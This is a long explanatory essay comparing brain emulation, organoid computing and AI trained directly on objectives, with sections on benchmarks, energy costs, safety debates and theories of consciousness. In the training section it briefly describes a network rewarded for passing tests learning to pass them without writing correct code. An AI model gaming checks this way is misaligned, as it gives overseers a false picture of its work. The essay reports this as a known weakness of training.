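The neurons mature with age. *Model systems for emulating human tissue and physiology in psychiatric research* (2025) reports that by 12 months, organoids have extensive electrical activity, insulation around some nerve fibres and active genes linked to memory. But a 2026 study in Nature by Stouffer, Miranda and colleagues found that stem cells go through their stages of development in a set order in mouse brains, and that this order broke down in mouse organoids. The European Research Council's *Lacking 'sense of time'* says the researchers next want to add substances from the stem cells' normal surroundings to see whether they restore the order.

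Most organoids also represent a single brain region and lack that region's normal inputs. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (2025) describes two human organoids that grew bundles of fibres to each other and developed more complex activity than single organoids or ones pressed together. In a brain, however, such connections have to reach the right places. *Spatially defined axonal guidance in neural organoids with micropatterned microfluidic channels* (2026) describes tiny channels whose asymmetric shape guides fibres mostly one way, for example from cortical tissue to tissue resembling the thalamus. Engineers could use such channels to build a rough layout of brain regions, although a real brain has far more pathways and much finer wiring.

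### Short lives, variation and few electrodes

Tissue on electrodes often lasts only months, and even a year is short for a system that might need decades of education. *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera, 2025) lists lifespan among the main obstacles, along with reproducibility and connecting the tissue to electronics. When a culture dies, nobody can copy what it learned into another, because no two cultures have the same connections. The CL1's built-in life support makes the cells easier to look after, but it doesn't solve this problem.

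Two organoids grown the same way can also contain different mixtures of cells. *Functional Neural Networks in Human Brain Organoids* (2024) says that researchers can reduce this variation by using chemicals to guide stem cells towards forming a particular brain region. The wiring will still differ, so the Santa Cruz team had to map every organoid before training it. The strength of the direct connections they measured explained about 45 percent of the variation in the organoids' best performances. Measuring these connections first might help other researchers choose promising tissue before spending days on it.

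The electrodes are perhaps the worst bottleneck. The Santa Cruz system could record from up to 1,024 electrodes and stimulate through 32, in organoids that may contain millions of neurons. The electrode plates are also flat and rigid, so they touch only one side of a soft, round organoid. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* says they reach only the neurons near the surface. In a bigger organoid, a larger share of the neurons would be out of reach.

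These problems explain why *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* (2026) still calls the combination of organoids and computers exploratory. None is obviously unsolvable, but AGI would probably require solving all of them in the same piece of tissue.

### The dispute over "sentience" and "intelligence"

Kagan and colleagues use the word "sentience" in the title of their DishBrain paper, and define it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Their cultures arguably fit that definition. The researchers also say the cultures show "synthetic biological intelligence" because the cultures organised their activity towards a goal.

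In 2023, researchers argued in Neuron, the journal that published the paper, that its results didn't justify such words. Most people take "sentient" to mean able to feel, and longer rallies in Pong don't show that the neurons can feel, whether or not such tissue could ever be conscious. The definition is also very broad. It covers an email filter that learns from the messages its owner deletes, because the filter responds to its input through adaptive internal processes, but hardly anyone would call the filter sentient.

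Kagan's team replied that they had defined "sentience" in the paper and that scientists don't agree on what it means. This defends the paper's text reasonably well, but it is a weaker defence of the title, which many more people will read. *Playing Brains* (2023) treats the claims of sentience and intelligence as raising ethical questions of their own. People who believe the cells can suffer may want to restrict the research, and people who get used to "sentience" meaning very little may ignore a real warning later.

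"Organoid intelligence" is easier to defend, because it names a goal. Its supporters can point out that "artificial intelligence" was also the name of a research programme long before computers could do much. But people may mistake it for a description of today's organoids, which forget a simple skill in less than an hour. The Santa Cruz team calls its field "adaptive organoid computation". Haussler says its goal is to advance brain research and treat disease, and that replacing computers with brain tissue would raise serious ethical issues, especially if the tissue were human.

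## How do both paths compare with AI built directly from computation?

Someone has to design each new ability for Spaun, and researchers still have no reliable way to teach neurons in a dish. Most AI companies avoid both problems without needing a map of the brain or a theory of thought. They choose an objective, such as predicting the next word in a text, and let a program adjust a large network until it does well.

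### Training towards an objective

Suppose a language model reads "4 + 3 =" and gives "seven" a probability of 0.2. By the logarithmic score that Centaur's developers used, its error *L* is 1.61. For each adjustable number *w* in the network, the training program calculates how a small change would affect the error, and then moves *w* in the direction that reduces it:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

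Here η is the learning rate. If raising a number slightly would raise the error by twice that amount, and η is 0.01, the program lowers that number by 0.02. It adjusts all the other numbers in the same way and moves on to more text. If the model later gives "seven" a probability of 0.6, its error has fallen to 0.51.

An ACT-R modeller has to write the rule that retrieves a sum, and Spaun's modellers had to build its number line. Developers who build AI directly from computation don't decide whether the network should look up the answer or calculate it. They often add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

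A weakness of this method is that a network learns what the objective rewards, which may not be what the developers wanted. For example, a network rewarded when its code passes a set of tests might learn to pass them without writing correct code.

### Aeroplanes and birds

Supporters of the direct route often compare it to the aeroplane. An AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Brenden Lake and colleagues quote in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), credits the success of artificial flight to people who "stopped imitating birds" and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in another textbook, uses the example of Icarus to suggest that someone who had studied only birds, bats and insects might strap feathers to his arms, flap and jump.

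Aerodynamics gives a better answer. The lift on a wing is

$$\text{lift} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,v^2\,S\,C$$

Here ρ is the density of the air, *v* is the speed, *S* is the wing's area and *C* depends on the wing's shape and angle. The equation has no term for feathers, so an engineer can get more lift from a bigger wing or higher speed without copying anything else about birds. If thinking follows general principles too, a machine could use them without having neurons.

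Dileep George, an AI researcher who takes ideas from the brain, finds the comparison with flight ironic. In *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2017), he points out that people got the idea of flight without flapping by watching eagles soar. He imagines a researcher who ignores birds, defines an objective for flight and ends up with a catapult, which sends things through the air and is sometimes the better tool, but doesn't fly.

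George compared the AI successes of the time to the catapult. One network was said to play the video game Breakout at a human level, but changing the brightness of the screen ruined its play. He wanted to reserve "human-level" for systems that learn from a few examples and can handle tasks unlike those in their training. His criticism was fair for the systems of 2017, but AI has since improved quickly on newer tests of some of these abilities.

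The aeroplane argument shows that copying isn't necessary, but it doesn't rule out brain emulation, since an exact copy of a bird would fly. AI has no equivalent of the lift equation. Training is more like the Wright brothers' wind tunnel experiments, in which they tested about 200 small wings to see which shapes worked. The Wrights also learned from birds, whose twisting wingtips helped give them the idea of twisting an aircraft's wings to keep it balanced.

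### The bitter lesson

The history of AI is better evidence for the direct route than the history of flight. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, who worked on the pole-balancing program of 1983, argues that general methods which use a lot of computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He gives four examples:

- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers had been trying to use people's understanding of the game.
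- In Go, search and learning from self-play succeeded about 20 years later, after a similar effort to build in human knowledge.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract.
- In vision, trained networks replaced programs that looked for features people had chosen, such as edges.

Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. If a hand-built design is worth a tenfold increase in computing power, and the price of computing halves every two years, a general method can make up the difference in less than seven years at no extra cost. It then keeps improving as prices fall, while improving the hand-built design takes another clever idea.

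In a related essay on Edge, Moravec compares engineering with evolution. He writes that the largest nervous systems doubled in mass about every 15 million years, while our machines grow more complex about 10 million times as fast. At that rate, engineers could cover half a billion years of animal evolution in about 50 years, using trial and error where they lack insight.

Sutton's lesson counts most against Spaun, ACT-R and Kurzweil's plan to work out what each brain region does, because all three build in a theory of how thinking works. It counts less against copying a connectome, which relies on a measured wiring map. But slicing a brain, learning how its synapses change and keeping an organoid alive all take more than cheaper computing, so neither biological path can benefit from it as much as the direct route does.

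In *A Better Lesson*, a reply published a week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that the direct route moves human work elsewhere rather than removing it. People still design the network, choose how to train it and label the data. Brooks cites a vision network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and can recognise red in different light. Engineers could build this ability into the network or collect enough labelled pictures to teach it, and Brooks counts both as putting in human knowledge.

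He also thinks Sutton ignores the total resources AI systems need. Neural networks in 2019 could need billions of examples to learn what a person learns from a handful, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for the brain.

Brooks is right that people still contribute a great deal. Sutton himself says that modern vision networks build in convolution, a design that lets them recognise an object anywhere in a picture. The two disagree about how much else to build in. Brooks also doubted that the field could sustain the rising cost of training, but companies have kept paying so far.

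### What the direct route can do

The test closest to what George asked for is probably ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. Players get no instructions and have to work out the goal and the rules by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that people can solve all the environments, while the best AI model when the test launched scored 0.50 percent. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 percent (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, July 2026).

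In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare models. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) also reports a score of 99.9 percent with different software, which includes OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The lower score is the fair one to compare with 0.50 percent, and it is still a huge gain in about six months.

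AI has also advanced quickly in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025 and that Astra later reached 97.6 percent. Between the two results, Epoch corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but these changes can't explain most of the difference.

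Another measure is the length of the tasks AI can finish. METR, which tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes about half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) reports a length of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

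ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. This seems right, since someone could solve every environment in the test and still be unable to run a pharmacy. The three tests also measure work done on a computer, while many human jobs require a body. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) pointed out that AI could beat anyone at chess but couldn't fetch the set from a shelf and lay out the pieces. They proposed an "embodied Turing test". An artificial beaver, for instance, would pass if it behaved just like a real one, including when building a dam.

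Other critics doubt that current methods will ever lead to AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI, according to *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, September 2026). Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026). LeCun still wants to train a network, but one that learns how the physical world behaves. If he is right, researchers would have a reason to change what they train, but not necessarily to copy a brain.

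### The three routes side by side

Most of the estimates of people, money and hardware in this table come from the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. The memo relies on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for many of its calculations, so they are rough. The electricity figures assume 700 watts for each H100, a common AI processor, and leave out cooling and other equipment.

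| | Simulation path | Synthetic biology path | Direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best demonstrated ability | Spaun 2.0 does 12 simple tasks; a fly model predicts which neurons drive feeding | Organoids learn to balance a simulated pole but forget within 45 minutes | Research-level maths; some tasks that take an expert 16 hours |
| Main limits | Wiring maps, recordings and the rules by which neurons learn | Blood supply, lifespan, electrodes and a reliable way to teach | Computing power, data and good objectives |
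| People and money | Fewer than 500 people and perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, for brain emulation | No reliable total; mostly university groups and small companies | About $100 billion to $200 billion a year for research and development |
| Power | About 14 megawatts for one human emulation | Very little for the tissue, much more to keep it alive | About 6 to 11 kilowatts for one copy of a leading model |
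| Inner workings | Equations known, but often not why a circuit works | Most neurons out of reach of the electrodes | Every number readable, but the method it carries out mostly unclear |

The direct route is ahead in ability partly because it has had more money. With a budget thousands of times larger, researchers would surely have mapped more brains by now. But money can't explain the whole difference, because a trained network, unlike Spaun, can learn a task that nobody has worked out how to do.

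The brain still needs far less energy to learn than AI does. Zador and colleagues say that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, so training GPT-3 took as much energy as almost 300 brains use in that time. However, a company can train a model once and then copy it, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

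A trained model's energy use looks better when measured per task. If a model uses eight H100s for one minute to write a 2,000-word memo, it consumes about 93 watt-hours. A person who spends four hours on the same memo uses about 80 watt-hours in the brain alone. The processors would normally serve many users at once, so the model might need much less energy per memo. Living tissue would have to use less energy than the model while doing equally useful work.

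### What neuroscience and AI have learned from each other

Convolution is the clearest example of an idea AI took from neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in small parts of the scene, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. A convolutional network similarly looks for a small pattern everywhere in an image. If each of 784 units were connected separately to every pixel of a 28-by-28 image, the layer would have 614,656 weights to learn. A convolutional layer can instead slide one 5-by-5 pattern across the image, which takes only 25 weights.

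Even this example isn't a straightforward copy, because the network uses the same 25 weights at every position. The memo calls this sharing biologically implausible, since neurons in different places have no access to each other's synapses.

People disagree more about the origins of reward learning. Zador and colleagues say that studies of animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired it. An appendix to the memo, mostly written by Claude, calls the link weak. It traces temporal-difference learning to psychology and the mathematical method of dynamic programming, and says that Sutton developed the algorithm nearly a decade before the 1997 finding that dopamine seems to carry the same error signal. On that timeline, psychology contributed to AI, which then helped neuroscientists interpret what they found in the brain.

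The appendix lists 20 major advances in AI and rates the influence of neuroscience as strong in two, weak in five and absent in the other 13, which include the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Zador and colleagues would classify at least some of these differently. But they agree that the two fields exchange ideas less often than they used to, and see this as a missed opportunity. They want to train more researchers who know both subjects well enough to judge which details of the brain AI can ignore.

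AI now contributes a great deal to neuroscience. Software that traces neurons through electron microscope images is helping to map the brains of flies and mice. It often uses convolutional networks, which were partly inspired by the cat's brain. Centaur started as a language model, and the designers of the *E. coli* viruses used a language model trained on DNA. As AI improves, both biological paths should get faster, but this doesn't help them catch up with AI.

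### Could an emulation arrive early enough to matter?

Some people who worry about AI hope that brain emulation could make the arrival of AGI safer. An emulated person would start with human values, and people could copy someone they trust to supervise AI systems or do safety research. This would help only if the emulation existed before the important decisions about AGI had been made.

The memo's author thinks this is very unlikely, and expects AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who co-wrote Zanichelli's report, suggests that a human brain could be emulated in the late 2040s on optimistic assumptions, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer.

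Schons seems to mean a model whose connections never change, which might behave plausibly only for seconds or minutes. To add learning, researchers would need to know how each type of synapse changes over hours and days. The best imaging methods destroy the tissue, so researchers can look at each synapse only once. Small errors could matter a lot, since sleep loss and common drugs can change how people learn and feel.

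AGI might solve many of these problems, but it couldn't make cells grow instantly. The memo gives rough times for the remaining steps:

| Step after AGI | Months |
|---|---|
| Work out how neurons respond and learn | 3 to 12 |
| Scan and test at least one mouse brain | 2 to 4 |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 |

The steps mostly have to happen in order, so they take 7 to 20 months in total. For example, lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature, regardless of the experimenter's skill.

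The finished emulation would also cost far more than a human worker. By the memo's central estimate, it needs the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, which cost about $40,000 an hour to rent. It could run at most about five times as fast as a person, because all the processors must finish each step of the simulation before any can start the next. Work that takes a person an hour would therefore cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior employee. Cheaper processors would narrow this gap, but they would also make ordinary AI cheaper.

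An emulation might still matter if governments agreed to halt AI development for a while. Suppose it takes *T* months to build, the halt has a constant chance *h* per month of collapsing, and earlier research would bring the emulation forward by Δ months. The research makes the difference only if the halt lasts until the earlier date but collapses before the later one. The chance of that is

$$P = e^{-hT}\left(1 - e^{-h\Delta}\right)$$

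The memo estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would save about 0.3 months. With *T* at 12, the chance peaks at about 0.9 percent, when *h* is 1/12. The memo also puts the chance of a halt in which emulations would be useful at 1 percent, which is a guess.

The conclusion depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If LeCun is right about language models and researchers need decades to find something better, emulation could arrive first. Much more money might speed it up. The dialogue *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, in which Sandberg took part, discusses one ambitious proposal, which its organiser calls "huge if true". The memo's author accepts that spending on the scale of the AI industry would bring emulation forward, but doesn't expect anyone to spend that much before AGI arrives. Given how fast AI is improving and how few people work on emulation, that expectation seems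 right.

### Would partial success mainly speed up ordinary AI?

The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a different objection. Its author thinks that AGI built the usual way would be extremely dangerous, so anything that brings it closer does harm. The argument has three steps:

1. Researchers will learn to emulate parts of the brain, or the brains of smaller animals, long before they can emulate a whole person.
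2. Those partial results could include some of what makes brains intelligent, and AI companies could combine them with ordinary training.
3. The safety benefit comes only at the end, because only something very close to a complete human would reliably have human values.

Suppose a team emulates a mouse well enough that its simulated cortex learns as a real one does. The team might only want to test its method before moving on to larger brains. But another group could make the cortex much bigger, leave out the rest of the mouse and train the cortex on text. The result might be a more capable AI with no reason to share our values.

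One commenter replies that AI companies are having no trouble improving their models anyway. The author answers that emulation is useful only if a human brain can do something AI can't. If so, someone will have put that ability into a computer before the emulation is finished, and AI companies could take it. This is a good answer to people who want emulations because they would be cleverer than AI, but a weaker one to people who want them for their human values, since those values needn't make an AI more capable.

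The longest reply, apparently by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, agrees that a project aimed at full human emulation would probably do harm, but defends mapping the brain's wiring. He thinks the cortex uses roughly the same learning method throughout, so small studies have already collected most of the data that would help someone copy that method. A map of the whole brain would add more about the areas that produce our basic drives, such as loneliness and compassion. These areas contain a few thousand groups of neurons, and biologists carefully describe only about ten a year. At that pace the work would take centuries, but a wiring map could show which groups to study first. Byrnes hopes this would help people design AI that cares about others.

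He also argues that copying a system without understanding it is impractical. He says even the fastest modern computer can't simulate the individual transistors of Pong, the 1972 arcade game, quickly enough to play it. He isn't worried about emulations that can't learn, because language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge.

The memo's appendix tries to put a number on the danger. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for 3 percent of AI progress, and that a $100 million investment in emulation would be about 7 percent of a year's relevant neuroscience spending. The expected speed-up is then

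$$0.03 \times 0.07 \times 365 \approx 0.8 \text{ days}$$

for each year until AGI. The high estimate is about four days. These figures come mainly from averages, but the essay's author is worried about a rare discovery that could matter far more than the average. Past contributions are also a poor guide to what a nearly complete emulation would reveal, because nobody has come close to building one.

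So far, partial success in mapping brains has done little for ordinary AI. Neither the map of mouse cortex nor the map of the fly's wiring has improved language models. The danger would be greater if researchers discovered how the brain learns from so few examples, because AI companies could use that discovery without a map of anyone's brain.

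## Would a simulated or a grown brain have a mind?

In this section, "strong AI" has its second sense, a machine that really has a mind. The debate is about understanding, which means having thoughts that are about something, and consciousness, which means that it feels like something to be the system. The two normally go together in people. Searle's best-known argument is about understanding, while most of the later arguments are about consciousness.

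### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him stories in Chinese, which he can't read, and questions about them. An English rule book tells him which symbols to pass back, based only on the symbols' shapes. Eventually his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

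*Can Computers Think?* puts the argument in steps:

1. A program consists only of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. A mind has contents, because its thoughts are about things.
3. Form alone isn't enough to produce content.
4. Therefore no program is enough by itself to produce a mind.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. According to the "systems reply", the man doesn't understand Chinese because he is only one part of the system, but the whole system does. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rule book and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

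This answer is weaker than it looks. If someone asked the man in Chinese whether he liked hamburgers, the program might answer yes even if he hated them. That would be some reason to think his head contained two systems with different opinions. Searle considers this and replies that the Chinese system knows only that one squiggle follows another. But whether it knows more than that is the point in dispute, so he needs a separate argument.

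### The brain simulator and the water pipes

Another reply comes closer to brain emulation. Suppose a program simulates the firing of every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. If the speaker understands the story, there seems to be no reason to deny that the program does too.

Searle replaces the computer with a system of water pipes in which each connection stands for a synapse. The man in the room looks up which valves to turn, and after all the right "firings", a Chinese answer comes out of the pipes. Searle thinks it is absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He argues that the system copies the form of the neuron firings but not the brain's power to cause a mind, so it is "simulating the wrong things about the brain".

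The system is hard to imagine at its true scale. If each of 100 trillion synapses acts once per second, and the man turns one valve per second, he needs about three million years to reproduce one second of the speaker's thought. We have no experience of anything like this, so our feeling that it couldn't understand is weak evidence.

Functionalists think that a mind depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends this view against the pipe example by pointing out that it seems just as strange for 100 billion neurons to produce consciousness, and yet they do. If our intuition is wrong about neurons, we shouldn't rely on it to rule out consciousness in pipes.

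Searle accepts that an artificial nervous system with neurons sufficiently like ours could think. He thinks one with a different chemistry perhaps could too, but considers that an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. So he has no objection in principle to the idea that a grown brain could have a mind, though he denies that a simulation has one just because it runs the right program.

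### Is thinking like fire or like addition?

Kary and Mahner, in *How Would You Know if You Synthesized a Thinking Thing?*, distinguish what a thing does in itself from the tasks it performs for something else. Different machines can perform the same task, but a process such as digestion consists of particular chemical changes. A computer model of digestion doesn't break down food, and a computer model of a fire isn't hot. They consider thinking, like digestion, to be something an organ does in itself. On their view, a perfect computer model of a person could replace her at a party without thinking.

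*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) compares simulating a hurricane with simulating a calculator. A simulated hurricane makes nothing wet because it has no real water or wind, but a simulated calculator really does add 2 and 2, because addition depends only on logical steps and the program carries them out. Whether a simulated brain has a mind depends on whether a mind is more like the hurricane or the calculator.

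The fire and calculator examples show what would follow if thinking were like burning or like calculating, but they don't settle whether functionalism is true. To make progress, one side needs a reason to think consciousness is like its own example, and gradual replacement is the best-known attempt to provide one.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers argues that any system organised in the same way as a conscious brain, in enough detail to fix its behaviour, has the same experiences. He starts by assuming the opposite and tries to show that the results are hard to believe:

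1. Suppose a silicon copy of a man's brain has the same organisation but no experience at all.
2. Surgeons replace one of the man's neurons with a chip. The chip detects the electrical and chemical signals that reach it, calculates what the neuron would have done and sends out the same signals.
3. They replace a second neuron, then a third, until only chips remain. His behaviour never changes, because each chip does its neuron's job.
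4. He was conscious at the start and by assumption isn't at the end, so his experience must either disappear suddenly or fade.
5. If it disappears suddenly, replacing a single neuron switches off a whole world of experience. Chalmers says that no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.
6. If it fades, there is a stage at which he watches a basketball game and sees only a dull pink where he used to see bright red. But he still says the shirts are bright red, and he believes it.
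7. A rational, attentive person would then be wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the assumption in step 1.

The argument also applies to the Chinese Room. The neurons could be replaced with tiny people instead of chips, and these people could gradually take over one another's work, keeping written records, until one person does everything. The organisation stays the same, so by the same reasoning the experience remains. It needn't belong to the person doing the work, who only keeps the process going.

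A second version of the argument concerns which experiences the copy has. Suppose silicon produces blue experiences where neurons produce red ones. A surgeon could install a silicon backup for part of a woman's brain, with a switch between the two. As the surgeon flipped the switch, her experience of an apple would change from red to blue and back, and she wouldn't notice. Chalmers found this even harder to believe than fading, although he later judged the fading argument stronger.

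### Objections to gradual replacement

Searle thinks the man might notice the change but be unable to say so. He would want to cry out that he was going blind, but would hear his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the remaining neurons fire exactly as they would have anyway, so nothing in the brain could correspond to the new belief or the panic. This reply is convincing unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain works.

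According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Ned Block objects to step 7 because it's wrong to call the man unimpaired when his ability to observe his own experience is failing badly. Chalmers calls him unimpaired because his brain has the same organisation as before. But the argument is supposed to show that organisation is all that matters, so it can't assume this.

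Mogensen himself objects that there may be a third possibility besides sudden loss and fading. Losing experience may be like going bald. There is no particular hair whose loss makes someone bald, and for a while it may be neither true nor false that he is. Suppose each experience is a single pattern of activity across much of the brain, and only neurons can produce it. As chips replace neurons, the overall pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is still *brain* activity. Halfway through, it is indeterminate whether the man has the original bright red experience or none, but he doesn't have a faint pink one. He isn't clearly mistaken about anything, so step 7 fails.

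Mogensen accepts that both of his assumptions, about vagueness and about whole-brain patterns, are controversial. He has shown only that someone who thinks silicon brains would lack experience can avoid Chalmers's conclusion, not that this view is right. I find it hard to imagine an experience that is neither definitely present nor definitely absent, but I also find it hard to imagine experience vanishing suddenly or fading unnoticed.

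Other philosophers doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does. If no chip could, Chalmers's principle might still be true, but it wouldn't apply to any real machine. A brain emulation that leaves out hormones or glial cells may also lack the organisation the argument requires. Chalmers says the surgeons would have to replace glial cells too if those cells played a part.

Carrying out the replacement wouldn't settle the argument either, because the man would report that nothing had changed even if his experience had gone. Chalmers admits that the man's report wouldn't be proof.

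### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it has causal structure as a whole that its parts lack separately. The amount of this structure is called Φ (phi). For a machine, Φ depends on how the physical parts affect one another, not on what the program represents.

A simplified early version of the measure works for a device with two switches. Suppose that at each tick, each switch copies the other's last position. Anyone who knows the device's present state can tell which of four states it was in before, which is 2 bits of information. If random signals replace the wires between the switches, neither switch reveals anything about its own past:

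$$\Phi = 2 - (0 + 0) = 2 \text{ bits}$$

If each switch instead copies its own last position, the whole device still reveals 2 bits, but each switch now supplies 1 bit without the other:

$$\Phi = 2 - (1 + 1) = 0$$

A laptop could simulate either device, but the laptop's own circuits would affect one another in much the same way each time. The theory's conclusion is the same for a simulated brain. In the CerebroSim simulation, each computer node worked through the equations for up to 19 million neurons, and the physical connections were those of the supercomputer, not of a brain. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) says that people generally consider the theory incompatible with functionalism, because the theory requires a physical causal structure that standard computers lack. Hardware with a separate physical unit for every neuron, connected as neurons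 are, might be different.

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, which is consistent with his theory, but many people would take this as a reason to reject the theory. Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain, because the number of ways to divide a system grows too quickly with its size.

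### Biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025), he defines biological naturalism as the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He allows that life needn't be based on carbon.

He argues in part that digital computation leaves out things brains do. In an algorithm, only the order of the steps matters. A computer could pause for an hour between two steps of an emulation and still get the same result, but a brain that stopped for an hour would die. Brains also have continuous electric fields and chemicals that drift between cells, which a computer can approximate but usually can't reproduce exactly. Some biological functions, such as metabolism, also need particular materials.

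These differences show that a brain isn't just a digital computer, but not that consciousness depends on any of them. Seth says he is giving reasons for doubt, not proving that conscious machines are impossible. He thinks artificial consciousness is unlikely on AI's current course but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

Other researchers replied in commentaries:

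- Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, welcomes the view but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If a machine could have them, being alive wouldn't be what matters.
- Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, also likes the biological approach. He thinks Seth probably took a wrong turn by building it on predictive processing, the theory that brains work by predicting their inputs.
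- *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and considers it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what a conscious system could be made of.

*only what is alive can be conscious* contrasts Seth's view with that of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, who hold that "life is inherently computational". If they are right, a detailed enough simulation might share whatever makes living things special.

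The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises a different problem in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* He imagines two systems that both learn, talk about themselves, cooperate and give up short-term gains for long-term goals. One version of biological naturalism implies that one could be conscious and the other not, purely because they are made of different materials. Consciousness would then play no distinctive part in what a mind can do, which is hard to accept. A biological naturalist can avoid this by saying that only living things could have all those abilities, but then a machine that had them would be evidence against the view.

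### Which path looks better on each view?

The verdict on each path depends on which theory is right:

| View | Faithful emulation on an ordinary computer | Living tissue organised like a brain | AI trained on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Yes | Yes | Possibly, with the right organisation |
| Searle | Not just by running the program | Yes | Not just by running the program |
| Integrated information theory | No | Very likely | No, on ordinary chips |
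| Biological naturalism | Unlikely | The most promising | Unlikely on current designs |

A functionalist can therefore accept a faithful emulation, but may not need one, since some other program might have the right organisation too. A biological naturalist would look first to living tissue. Someone who isn't sure can weight the views, as Chandaria and colleagues do with a more elaborate model. Suppose a woman gives functionalism a weight of 80 percent and the two theories that reject ordinary computers 10 percent each. If she thinks an emulation has a 90 percent chance of being conscious under functionalism and a 5 percent chance under each of the others, her overall estimate is

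$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.73$$

If she instead gives functionalism only a 20 percent chance of being true, the estimate falls to 0.22, although the emulation is the same. Living tissue organised like a human brain would score highly either way, because none of these theories is a reason to doubt that it has a mind. But researchers can't grow such tissue, and a functionalist would think an accurate emulation more likely to have a mind than a dish of neurons with the wrong connections.

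Chandaria and colleagues, including Seth, found a similar spread when they applied their model to current language models. Their estimates ran from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which theories they favoured and how they read the evidence. They present this as a test of how much the assumptions matter, not as a measured range.

### Is the virtual fly conscious?

When people began posting videos of virtual flies playing games, one Reddit user worried that they were torturing the fly. Mineault replied that "virtual fly brains are not conscious" and that nobody had uploaded a fly. He points out that the wiring map leaves out much of what a faithful simulation needs, such as the exact strength of each synapse.

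This is good evidence that the models aren't faithful copies, so even a functionalist has little reason to credit them with a fly's experiences. It is weaker evidence that they have no experience at all, and it wouldn't apply to a much better model. Under integrated information theory and biological naturalism, even a better model wouldn't be conscious if it ran on an ordinary computer. Nobody has established whether living flies are conscious, so even a perfect copy of one might have no experience.

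### Are brain organoids conscious?

Brain organoids are harder to dismiss as possible minds, because they are alive and made of real neurons. Seth, though, does not think being alive is enough for a mind. The word "sentience" in the DishBrain paper's title does not establish that its neurons have one.

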